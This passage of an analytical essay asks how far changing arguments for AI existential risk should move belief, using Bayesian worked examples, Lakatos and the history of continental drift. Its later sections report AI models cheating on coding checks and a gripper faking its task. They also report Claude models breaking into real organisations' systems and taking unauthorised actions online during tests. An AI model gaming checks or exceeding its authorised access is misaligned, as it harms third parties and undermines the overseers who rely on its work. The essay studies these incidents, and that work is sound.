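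On misalignment, Amodei rejects the claim that a powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He calls it "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people have mistaken for proof. He says it assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found their models to be psychologically far more complicated. He defends a version he considers more moderate and robust, in which AI systems behave unpredictably, some of that behaviour will be persistent, and some will be destructive. He argues that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control is dangerous enough even without a specific account of how things go wrong. He also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, because companies train them by similar methods that could all fail in the same way. He does not claim that things are certain, or even likely,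 to go wrong.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a mostly friendly commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that writers used the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it makes the mechanics easier to follow. An AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way, since power would help with all of them.

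That answers the objection to "single" and "narrow", but Amodei also objected to the assumption that AIs pursue their goals coherently. One of his defenders argued that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, and still just write the software, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to do whatever makes finished code most likely. People, too, can often follow an argument for doing something extreme without feeling any inclination to do it. The reply was that somebody else could then build a less restrained system, which would be more powerful. Mowshowitz likewise expects the psychological complexity to disappear as systems become more capable. The disagreement depends on MIRI's claim that long tasks demand relentless persistence, which people can study as AIs take on longer tasks.

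Some defenders of the original argument also questioned the motives behind Amodei's essay. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it part of a messaging strategy in which the AI industry caricatures its critics, dismisses their case as too theoretical and demands proof of disaster before it will change course. A forum commenter suspected that Amodei's reasoning was partly motivated, noting that the dangers he still accepts are conveniently those that Anthropic is well placed to detect and fix.

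Anthropic has an obvious motive to describe the risk as real but manageable. If catastrophe is nearly certain, it shouldn't be building these systems, and if there is no danger, it loses much of its reason for presenting itself as the careful company. But MIRI has a motive too, having staked its reputation on the stronger claim for two decades, and neither motive shows which account of AI is correct. It is also unclear whether Amodei softened his view. Mowshowitz found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, so Amodei may always have held the milder view, in which case there was no change to explain.

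### Faulted for changing and faulted for staying the same

People who prioritise AI risk can fairly feel that they can't win. Ngo found it worrying that the field had replaced its reasons, and Collier found it worrying that Yudkowsky hadn't. Sometimes the same critics say both. Barnett and Erdil object that Yudkowsky's theory never changes whatever happens, and they have also called it suspicious that people in AI safety offer so many different arguments for one conclusion. Economists, Erdil pointed out, give roughly the same case against tariffs. (One blogger replied that economists have vast amounts of data on tariffs.)

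The complaint that the arguments for AI risk have changed and the complaint that they haven't can't both work in their simplest form. A field's arguments either change or stay the same. Someone who would trust the conclusion less in either case should trust it less already, and learning which happened gives them no further reason to lower their confidence.

Ngo and Collier are better read as both looking for some sign that the conclusion could change. Ngo was troubled that it survived a change in the reasons for it, and Collier that it survived a change in the facts about AI. Someone who prioritises AI could reassure both in the same way. They would say roughly how much of their confidence depends on each premise. When a premise failed, they would lower their estimate immediately, without waiting to see whether a substitute turned up, and raise it again only if the substitute came with its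 own evidence. If part of their case didn't depend on how people build AI, they would say so, and wouldn't count each new technique as confirmation. Over ten years of surprises, they would sometimes revise their estimate downward.

Garfinkel's record fits this pattern. He cut his estimate about tenfold when he lost confidence in the sudden jump, raised it to a few per cent by 2023, and gave reasons both times. The reader who became more hopeful about language models and more worried about training on long tasks also fits, although a critic might be suspicious that the two changes cancelled out. MIRI fits less well. Its leaders have rebuilt most of the steps in their argument and no longer rely on a sudden jump, yet their estimate is above 90%.

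MIRI could answer that a person should change their mind only when they learn something relevant, and that nothing seen so far in weak systems is evidence about what a superintelligence would do. That position is consistent, but it means the 90% estimate has to come entirely from general reasoning, and people who have followed that reasoning closely for years, including Garfinkel and Christiano, have reached much lower estimates.

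## How far a change of reasons should move a belief

Ngo said that changes of mind within a field are weak evidence against its importance. Dai replied that they count against it only if there are more of them than one would expect in an important field. The two continued the discussion in the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* and came close to agreeing.

Ngo replied that the expected amount "is not a special point". He had found more changes than he had thought there were, so he thought slightly less of the original arguments. He held that someone who goes from thinking the arguments "absolutely incredible" to thinking them "very very good" should become slightly less confident that AI safety is important, even if very very good arguments are exactly what one would expect an important field to have.

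Dai then realised that he had misread Ngo as saying that people should lose confidence simply on learning that some changes had happened, for instance if they had left the field early and later come back. He agreed that someone who finds more change than they had thought there was should become less confident, and asked why Ngo had thought there had been so little. The remaining difference between them was mostly in their starting points. Dai had followed the arguments for years and the changes were about what he would have expected, while Ngo was a newcomer who had thought the case was more settled.

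### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far evidence should move a belief. It multiplies the odds that the belief is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Someone who thinks a claim is as likely true as false has odds of 1 to 1. If they learn something three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, their odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally likely either way does not change the odds, however surprising it is.

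Dai's test therefore leaves out half of the comparison. He asked how much the arguments for an important cause would change, but not how much they would change if the cause were unimportant. If people who worry about imaginary dangers change their arguments constantly, a field could change its arguments somewhat more than important fields usually do and still look important. Ngo's reasoning needs the same comparison, because more change than expected should lower confidence only if change is more common in unimportant fields. He seems to have assumed that it is, which is plausible, since bad arguments are easier to refute than good ones.

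Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that, under this rule, nobody can expect evidence they haven't yet seen to make them more confident on average, because evidence that could raise a belief must also have a chance of lowering it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump won an election and is about to open a newspaper. They have a 99% chance of rising one point, to certainty, and a 1% chance of falling 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

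It follows that if replacing an argument should lower confidence in AI risk, some other outcome must raise it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. An outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain danger is real. Critics spend several years examining a community's argument for it. The argument may hold up, or it may fail, in which case the community may either replace it with another argument for the same conclusion or give up the conclusion.

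Suppose that if the danger is real, the first argument stands 30% of the time, the community replaces it 60% of the time, and the community gives up the conclusion 10% of the time. The first argument usually fails even when the danger is real, because early work on a new subject usually contains mistakes. If the danger is not real, the first argument stands only 10% of the time. In that case, a stubborn community replaces the argument 70% of the time and gives up the conclusion 20% of the time, while a responsive community replaces it 30% of the time and gives up the conclusion 60% of the time.

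| What happens | If the danger is real | If not, in a stubborn community | If not, in a responsive community | Belief afterwards, stubborn | Belief afterwards, responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first argument stands | 30% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| The community replaces it | 60% | 70% | 30% | 46% | 67% |
| The community gives up the conclusion | 10% | 20% | 60% | 33% | 14% |

In the stubborn community, a replacement is a little less likely if the danger is real (60%) than if it isn't (70%), so seeing one moves the outsider's odds that the danger is real from even to 6 to 7, or 46%. In the responsive community the figures are 60% and 30%, so the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. In both communities, the outsider's average belief across the two outcomes, a replacement or no replacement, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50%.

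On these figures, Ngo and Dai can both be right. Ngo was describing someone who believes the first argument has stood up to criticism and then discovers that the community has replaced it. That person should be at 75% before the discovery, and should drop 29 points if the community is stubborn or 8 if it is responsive. Someone who starts at 50% and learns the whole history at once should end up slightly below 50% if the community is stubborn and well above it if the community is responsive. Anyone who already knew the history, as Dai did, has no reason to change their confidence now.

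The example treats all replacement arguments alike. A listener who can judge the new argument should also consider how good it is and how many others people tried first, since someone who tries ten arguments will often find one that convinces.

### How readily people give up

The two communities differ only in how often they give up the conclusion when it is false. With the other figures fixed, that rate determines whether a replacement should leave the outsider more or less confident than at the start.

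| Chance of giving up if the danger is not real | Belief after a replacement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 86% |

On these figures, a replacement should raise the outsider's belief only if the community would have given up more than 30% of the time with an imaginary danger. How often people give up also has to depend on whether the danger is real. Suppose they drop the subject 60% of the time either way, perhaps because funding runs out. Suppose also that the first argument still stands 30% of the time for a real danger and 10% for an imaginary one. The community then replaces it 10% of the time for a real danger and 30% for an imaginary one, so a replacement should cut the outsider's belief to 25%. Many departures are therefore a good sign only if people left because the reasons had failed.

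### People who gave up the conclusion

Some people have left for that reason. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in Transformer, describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. Garriga-Alonso thinks current methods will be enough, partly because training costs too much and improves models too slowly for any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, progress has also been very smooth, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. Someone who had accepted the classic argument's account of why people get only one chance, and then stopped believing in the sudden jump, would reason this way.

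In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new estimate, he assumed that alignment research would make no further progress. He had found current models better aligned than he expected.

Other people have described similar changes online. One forum member came to think that good values are much simpler to learn than the forum's members generally believe. That person no longer expects AI systems to fake good behaviour and now doubts the danger as a whole. A blogger who had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence* in about 2016 gave up most of that worry, arguing that nobody was close to building AGI, that superintelligence was an incoherent idea, and that any mind able to invent explanations would work its way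 towards good moral ones.

Hundreds of people responded to the blogger, who answered the best objections in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. The blogger admitted that the attack on the orthogonality thesis had been confused and conceded that a machine able to think extremely fast would have a big advantage over people. The blogger also had no proof that such a machine would be less dangerous than a human psychopath. "Am I back to being a doomer, just with longer timelines?" the blogger asked, before deciding that some important differences remained. This sceptic lost several reasons for a conclusion but kept most of the conclusion. Ngo worried about the same pattern among people who fear AI.

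In April 2023, Sarah Constantin published an essay explaining why she was not an "AI doomer", based mostly on her doubt that modern machine learning would acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. In *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she no longer had this doubt or stood by the essay, but that on an emotional level she still wasn't worried.

### Why these cases are hard to count

A list of people who changed their minds doesn't give the rate the example needs. Hurford and Barnett (2017) came closer by matching 184 people who answered surveys of effective altruists in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 dropped it from that level. AI became the single top cause for 24 people and lost that place for 13.

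Some effective altruists therefore did stop prioritising AI while the arguments were changing. Hurford and Barnett reported these numbers as shares of all 184 people, but the relevant share is of those who had prioritised AI in 2015. Seven departures would suggest a responsive community if that group had 20 people, but not if it had 100. The survey also didn't ask why people had changed their minds, and it missed anyone who had stopped answering.

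Two years later, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* (2019) found that 42% of 1,944 respondents favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined the movement. Most of those who changed moved away from global poverty, and most moved towards the long-term future, the category that includes AI risk. This shows that members are willing to change causes, but it is much weaker evidence that they are willing to abandon AI, since most of the changes were towards its category. More involved members also rated AI risk higher. They may have learned more about it or adopted their friends' views, and people who found the case weak may have become less involved.

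It is also hard to say who counts as having given up. Dalrymple's new estimate is about a seventh of his old one, but at 5–8% it is still higher than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Garfinkel's fell about tenfold, but he still favoured more work on AI safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a worry that has come down over the past five years, because some older concerns don't apply to language models. It also gives a guess that the work is only 10–20% done and expresses doubt that researchers will finish in time. A survey would find a large change in such people's probabilities but none in their priorities.

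Leaving a job shows even less. The alignment researcher who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* left after failing to produce results that would persuade funders to continue, and used the rest of the title to urge readers to stay. Garriga-Alonso did leave because of a change of view, but the new view was that existing methods would work. Someone can believe that and still think the danger was real.

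Some people may also have changed their minds and stayed in the field. In an online discussion of an essay arguing that alignment was largely succeeding, one reader called this great but "a bit emotionally difficult", after a career spent hoping to solve an almost impossible problem. Another agreed, and wanted to be sure that people in the field weren't holding on to a problem that might not exist just because it gave them meaning. People who notice this temptation in themselves can guard against it, but it is still a reason to expect fewer people to leave than the evidence would justify.

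Timing also limits what the published cases can show. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later, and most of the people involved cite the behaviour of language models. The arguments had changed by 2019, before those models were impressive, and largely because people took old criticisms more seriously. A change of mind after using a chatbot in 2025 is little evidence of whether people in 2017 would have stopped believing in AI risk if they had found nothing to replace the argument from a sudden jump. The evidence is good enough to rule out a community in which nobody ever gives up the belief, but it can't distinguish a 20% chance of giving up from a 60% chance. A replacement argument should slightly lower the outsider's starting belief if the chance is 20%, but raise it to 67% if the chance is 60%.

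### When the old and new arguments share a premise

The classic argument and the prosaic alignment argument both depend on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours, but the example treats each argument as entirely right or entirely wrong. If one argument fails, how much that should lower confidence in the other depends on which step failed.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI systems will have such goals. The old argument also requires a sudden jump, and the new one also requires that people depend on AI too heavily to correct it. If each of these also has a 50% chance, and all three are independent, then each argument has a 25% chance of being sound, and there is a 37.5% chance that at least one is.

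| What a person learns | Chance that at least one argument is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 37.5% |
| There will be no sudden jump | 25% |
| AI systems won't have conflicting goals | 0% |
| The old argument is unsound, but not why | 17% |

Someone who learns only that the old argument has failed should become more doubtful of the new one too, because the fault may lie in the step the two arguments share. But if they also learn that the fault was the sudden jump, they have no reason to doubt the new argument more than before. If people in the field say which step they have stopped believing, outsiders can keep their confidence in everything else.

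Critics of the classic argument attacked both the steps specific to it and the step it shares with the newer, prosaic argument. Doubts about a sudden jump in capability don't affect the prosaic argument. Criticism of the coherence arguments, which were meant to show that an advanced AI would pursue its goals without limit, applies to the shared step. It doesn't refute that step, because people also expect bad goals for other reasons, such as the way training works. But anyone who had relied on the coherence arguments should have become less confident in the newer argument as well as the older one.

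A shared premise also makes a replacement argument easier to find. If only one step has failed, people can change that step and keep the rest, whether or not the danger is real. A replacement found this way is weaker evidence than an argument with new premises.

### Expecting the reasons to change

Anyone who knew how often early arguments fail should have allowed for that in advance. In the worked example, a person who has just read the community's first argument should stay at 50% until critics have examined it, and move to 75% only if it survives. Someone who was fully persuaded by *Superintelligence* in 2014 treated a new argument as if it had already survived years of scrutiny. Part of their later loss of confidence corrected that mistake.

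Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating is about the same failure to allow for what one will learn later, though he mostly discusses people whose worry rises. He argues that the chance of a belief ever becoming x times as strong can't be more than 1 in x. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks there is a 20% chance of one day putting it at 10% should already be at 2% or more, because those cases alone bring their average future estimate to 2%. By the same limit, someone who puts the risk at 99% should think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever be as low as 90%.

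He broke the limit himself, or came close to it. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together, these figures implied that if he one day faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out fine. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the rule, he should have thought a rise that large less than 50% likely. He wondered whether he had received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, and allowed that he might simply have been wrong.

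People can still expect their worry to move in a particular direction. In an example that Carlsmith owes to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, and their chance of dying will then rise to 10%. In the same way, a person who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to grow more worried as it gets closer, and then less worried if all goes well. Rising concern among people who follow AI therefore doesn't prove bias. But the chance of dying in the boat rises only from 8% to 10%, and someone who raised it to 50% when no sign appeared would need another reason.

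*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a public discussion at Harvard, 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Every self-described expert who changed their estimate lowered it. A newcomer who had known this in advance should have either raised their estimate before attending or suspected that the event would persuade them whatever the truth was. Attendees also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates stayed the same. The study suggests that the experts were better able to weigh points such as whether training on human writing makes language models easier to align. If so, they responded to an argument for less concern, as members of a responsive community would.

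Carlsmith once heard someone worried about AI say that they would let experience increase their concern, but would let only abstract arguments reduce it. He objected that this is "not how it works". The policy breaks the balance that Bayes' rule requires, because experience could raise the person's confidence but never lower it. A field that followed it would behave at least as badly as the stubborn community.

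He also warned against taking the arithmetic too literally. Few people have settled expectations about every argument they might later hear, so an old estimate may have been careless. Someone who now thinks it was far too low or too high should say "oops" and move as far as necessary. In a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, he said that even as AI systems became more capable, one could end up "comforted on net" if researchers were also learning to understand and control them and people were refuting the old arguments for concern. He did not think that was happening.

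## Whether the newer arguments predict anything new

One way to test a new argument is to check whether it led anyone to expect something that then happened. This is more direct than guessing how stubborn a community is, which an outsider must do if they know only that the community replaced its argument. The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science around this check, and he meant it for people who keep a conclusion while changing the assumptions around it.

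### Lakatos's test

Lakatos (1973) began *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, with Karl Popper's rule that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will say in advance which observation would make them give it up. Critics who call Yudkowsky's theory unfalsifiable, a charge S.K. tried to answer, apply much the same standard. Lakatos thought Popper's rule ignored how scientists behave. When facts contradict a theory, they usually invent a hypothesis to rescue it, or call the problem an anomaly and work on something else. He suspected that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if Popper had asked what would change their minds.

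Lakatos proposed judging research programmes, each a series of theories that share what he called a hard core. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. A protective belt of other assumptions surrounds the core, such as how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change something in the belt. They have little choice, because the core predicts very little alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example that nobody can use Newton's laws to predict what they will see in the night sky without assumptions about the planets' positions, masses and speeds.

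When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet as the cause and calculated where it should be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to that spot. He also proposed an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody ever found one, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions predict novel facts and some of those predictions come true. By novel he meant facts that nobody had imagined or that rival programmes contradicted. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did, after both men had died. Newton's theory gets no such credit for implying that a dropped stone falls, because everyone already knew that. A programme is degenerating if its supporters revise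 it only to fit facts they already know.

A progressive programme can still be false. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory even though it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit, and the theory later turned out to be wrong. He also accepted that a young programme may need decades before it predicts anything, and that people can honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, provided they keep its record public.

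His friend Paul Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this patience made the test useless. What looks like decline may be the start of a long advance, so without a time limit scientists can't use the test to decide when to abandon a research programme. If they may wait, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" But a time limit would bring back the hasty rejection that Lakatos had criticised in others.

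Lakatos has no good answer for someone deciding when to quit a field or stop funding it. This matters less for deciding how confident to be, because someone can lower their confidence a little with each failed prediction without setting a deadline.

### A conclusion that outlived its mechanism

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, began arguing in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and then drifted apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how scholars have explained the theory's eventual success, lists his evidence. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents share sequences of rock and many fossils from before the supposed split. Ancient glaciers also left debris in places as far apart as India and southern Brazil, which makes little sense if those places have never moved.

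Wegener had no workable explanation for what moved the continents. He thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, pushed by tidal forces and by a force driving them away from the poles, but critics showed that both forces were far too weak. His only geophysical evidence was an apparent change in Greenland's longitude, which, according to *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013), later turned out to be a measurement error. By the 1940s he had few followers.

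Henry Frankel applied Lakatos's method to this history in 1979. He counted three rival programmes, whose supporters believed, respectively, that the Earth was shrinking, that continents and oceans had stayed roughly where they first formed, and that the continents moved sideways. Supporters of drift changed their mechanism more than once. In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it, so they don't have to plough through anything.

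Hess's version had a testable consequence. The Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses, and volcanic rock preserves the field's direction as it cools. Surveys had already found magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews pointed out in 1963 that if the floor spreads from the ridges, the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. In 1966 Walter Pitman presented a survey across a Pacific ridge that showed remarkably symmetrical stripes, and within about a year most geologists had accepted the theory. Frankel attributed its acceptance to the successful prediction of mirrored stripes.

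Supporters of drift thus held a conclusion for more than fifty years, discarded its first rationale, and were right. Anyone who had set a thirty-year limit on the idea would have given up in 1942. Frankel also found that Lakatos had been too strict about the hard core, because Frankel counted the mechanism as part of drift's core and its supporters had changed it. This helps in judging AI risk, because people could argue indefinitely about whether the sudden jump belonged to the core, and it matters more whether anyone predicted something new after dropping it.

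Scholars disagree about whether Wegener's early followers deserve credit. Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, thought they did, because the evidence from rocks on land was as good when nearly everyone rejected drift as it was afterwards. Naomi Oreskes thought the similarities Wegener relied on depended too much on the observer, unlike the measurements of the 1960s. Robert Wood thought drift and plate tectonics were different theories. If he is right, the success of plate tectonics does not vindicate people who believed in drift, just as a catastrophe caused by terrorists using AI would not vindicate someone who had expected a machine to seize control.

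The comparison with AI also fails in an important way. Wegener had observations that needed explaining but no workable mechanism, so when the forces he proposed proved too weak, the fossils and coastlines still counted in favour of drift. In 2014, people who worried about AI had a detailed mechanism but almost nothing to observe, since nobody had built advanced AI. When people stopped expecting a sudden jump, they had only other arguments to support their concern.

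### A conclusion kept by repairs

Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. He granted that Marxists had begun with bold predictions. They expected that workers would become poorer in absolute terms, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed country, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions of their own and no conflicts of interest with each other.

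All four predictions failed. Workers' living standards rose, the revolution came in industrially backward Russia, Hungarians rebelled in 1956, and China and the Soviet Union fell out. Marxists explained each failure, accounting for rising wages, for example, with a theory of imperialism. Newtonians had plenty of explanations too, but Lakatos objected that Marxists devised every one of theirs after the event and that none led them to a surprising prediction that came true.

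Lakatos was hardly neutral, and he chose both of his main examples knowing how they had ended. But we can still use his contrast to ask, for each change in the case for AI risk, what the people who made the change expected to see and whether they said so beforehand.

### What the core of the case would be

Nobody seems to have published an appraisal of AI risk by Lakatos's method, so any division into core and belt is a first attempt. The nearest work is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which starts from Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists choose between frameworks by shared but imprecise values, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. It adds a margin of safety under worst-case uncertainty to these values. That addition may justify precautions against a danger before anyone has tested the theory behind it, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to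 be true.

The core could be the idea that Garfinkel found in both the classic argument and Christiano's, that AI systems more powerful than people and with different goals would do things people could not stop. It can't be the headline priority, "AI should come first", because that is a recommendation and no observation follows from it. Dropping the sudden jump or replacing hand-written goals with learned ones changes the belt around the core. Adding misuse widens the core to something like "advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe", which is compatible with almost any observation.

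Richard Nunan, another of the philosophers in the review, held that a fact is novel only if supporters of a rival theory have not already used it and can't readily explain it. People worried about AI have some rivals who still expect a sudden jump and others who expect AI to become powerful and turn out well. A fact that surprises only the first group is evidence about how AI develops, but it may not be evidence of danger.

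### Small failures first

In a July 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel drew a clear forecast from gradual AI progress. If many AI systems of middling ability were in use throughout the economy, he expected to see failures that fell well short of destroying the world before any system could do worse. If training methods tended to produce deceptive systems, he expected clumsy and fairly harmless deceptions first. When his interviewer objected that a superintelligent AI would know not to give any warning, Garfinkel answered that weaker systems would already have given one.

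A simulated robot gripper had learned in training to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be handling the object when it wasn't. He compared this to tourists who pose for photographs as though propping up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. He already knew of the gripper when he made his forecast, so the forecast was partly an extrapolation. It was still uncertain whether such failures would keep appearing as systems became more capable, and whether they would occur outside the laboratory.

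They have done both. The cheating on coding tasks that Yudkowsky and Soares cite closely resembles the gripper's trick, since the system passes the check without doing the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the clearest failures outside the laboratory, four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

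The rate of incidents depends on which records Anthropic searched. It first searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that these involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million records of many kinds for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because most people don't ask a model to attack anything and the released models have safeguards.

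So half of Garfinkel's forecast has come true, in incidents more serious than the simulated gripper. They don't support the other half, about deception, because Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they were doing.

How much this should worry someone depends on what they believed before. Suppose, for illustration, that they give equal weight to three possibilities and roughly estimate how likely visible small failures are under each.

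| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of visible small failures | Belief after seeing them | Belief if none had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, serious alignment problem | 33% | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| Gradual progress, minor alignment problem | 33% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Sudden jump | 33% | 30% | 17% | 58% |

On these figures, the failures mainly count against a sudden jump. They also make a serious alignment problem more likely, but mostly because the person had given some weight to a jump, and part of that weight now shifts to a serious problem. Someone who had already ruled out a jump and was evenly split between a serious and a minor problem would raise their probability of a serious one only from 50% to 60%. Many sceptics expected accidents too, since accidents happen with every technology.

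Garfinkel also forecast visible failures, but he saw them as a reason to worry less because they would give people time to prepare and a chance to learn by trial and error. He would have been surprised if safety techniques that worked on weaker systems were no use on stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso later gave a similar reason for leaving the field. Proponents of the prosaic alignment argument therefore can't claim small failures as support for their view alone. They need evidence that people will not learn enough from those failures.

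The incidents provide a little evidence. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it seven months later while collecting records to share with METR. Its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed the whole set of records. Garfinkel had said that people "should probably have noticed" any fundamental problems by the time advanced systems were in wide use, but this failure went unnoticed for months even though it was visible in the records.

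Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. More troublingly, Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with its models. The milder version came first, as Garfinkel expected, and people noticed it, but the fault was still there when the consequences grew. Someone less worried could fairly answer that Anthropic then changed its practices, that the damage was limited, and that trial and error usually works this way.

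Garfinkel also expected, following his colleague Eric Drexler, that AI systems built along the way would help people monitor other AI systems. This has happened. AI helped review 9.2 million records, more than any human staff could have read. But both the reviewer and the systems under review were Claude, a kind of dependence Christiano had worried about. Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in this review, and the first stage of the scan looked for simple signs such as web addresses. METR's planned independent review should be a better check.

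### Learned goals

Readers of the older argument could reasonably infer that machines would have trouble grasping what people want, because nobody could write down human values precisely. Garfinkel replied that nobody can precisely specify how to recognise faces or fly helicopters either, yet machine learning had already produced systems that do both, so systems might learn human preferences in the same way. The sceptics predicted better on this point, since today's language models usually understand loosely worded requests. Some people who used to fear AI say this reassured them.

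Those who now stress learned goals think the difficulty lies in target loading, or getting a system to adopt the intended goal, since a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Ngo listed this problem in 2019, before any chatbot was capable enough to challenge the older arguments, so it was not a repair made to fit the facts. It also implied that researchers should look for misbehaviour by systems that understand their instructions.

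Anthropic's diagnosis matches that description fairly closely. According to Anthropic, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task. No one had written a goal telling them to do this. Training had apparently made them more driven to finish than their developers wanted, or not inclined enough to stop and check.

The rival explanation is that people made the mistake. Testers asked the models to break into a target, told them it was simulated, and accidentally connected them to the internet. A human security tester in the same position might have done some damage too. This doesn't explain another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. Testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. The safeguards were off in that test as well, but nobody had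 misled the model about being connected.

The incidents fit some versions of the learned-goals argument much better than others. A model that overdoes an assigned task in plain view is acting more like the persistent systems that MIRI thinks long tasks require than like Christiano's influence-seeking systems. But MIRI also expects such systems to end up killing everyone on Earth, and four break-ins during hacking tests are very weak evidence for that.

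Researchers also produce misaligned systems on purpose. Transformer describes work on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Researchers try to make a model misbehave in a small artificial setting, to learn how hard that is and which remedies work. A success shows that a kind of misbehaviour is possible, but gives much less evidence about how often it would arise unprompted. An unintended failure, such as Anthropic's, is therefore better evidence for the argument.

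### Misuse

The forecast that people would misuse AI was also on record early, since Garfinkel helped write a paper on the subject in 2018, before Adamczewski described the shift. But it is hard to find anyone who disagreed with it. Criminals and governments take up most useful technologies, and by the time of the 2020 interview people could already use AI to make convincing fake videos. Ordinary misuse of AI is not a novel fact by Nunan's definition, because sceptics expected it just as much.

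A bolder forecast would be that AI will let a small group do damage that once required a state. In the break-ins, a model without safeguards got into real organisations' systems when nobody wanted it to, so someone who had such a model and did want to break in could presumably do so. The incidents therefore support the misuse argument at least as well as they support fears about misaligned goals. Their support for the misuse argument doesn't depend on whether the model or the testers were at fault, but the incidents fell far short of a catastrophe.

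| Change in the argument | What people could expect from it beforehand | What has happened | Who else expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the sudden jump | Small, visible failures and clumsy deceptions before serious ones | Break-ins during tests, without concealment; cheating on coding tasks | Optimists, who thought it would help |
| Replacing hand-written goals with learned ones | Misbehaviour by systems that understand what people want | Models that disregarded warning signs to finish a task | Few sceptics predicted it, but many can explain it as human error |
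| Adding misuse | More harm by people as AI improves | Models able to break into real systems | Nearly everyone |

### The forecast that did surprise people

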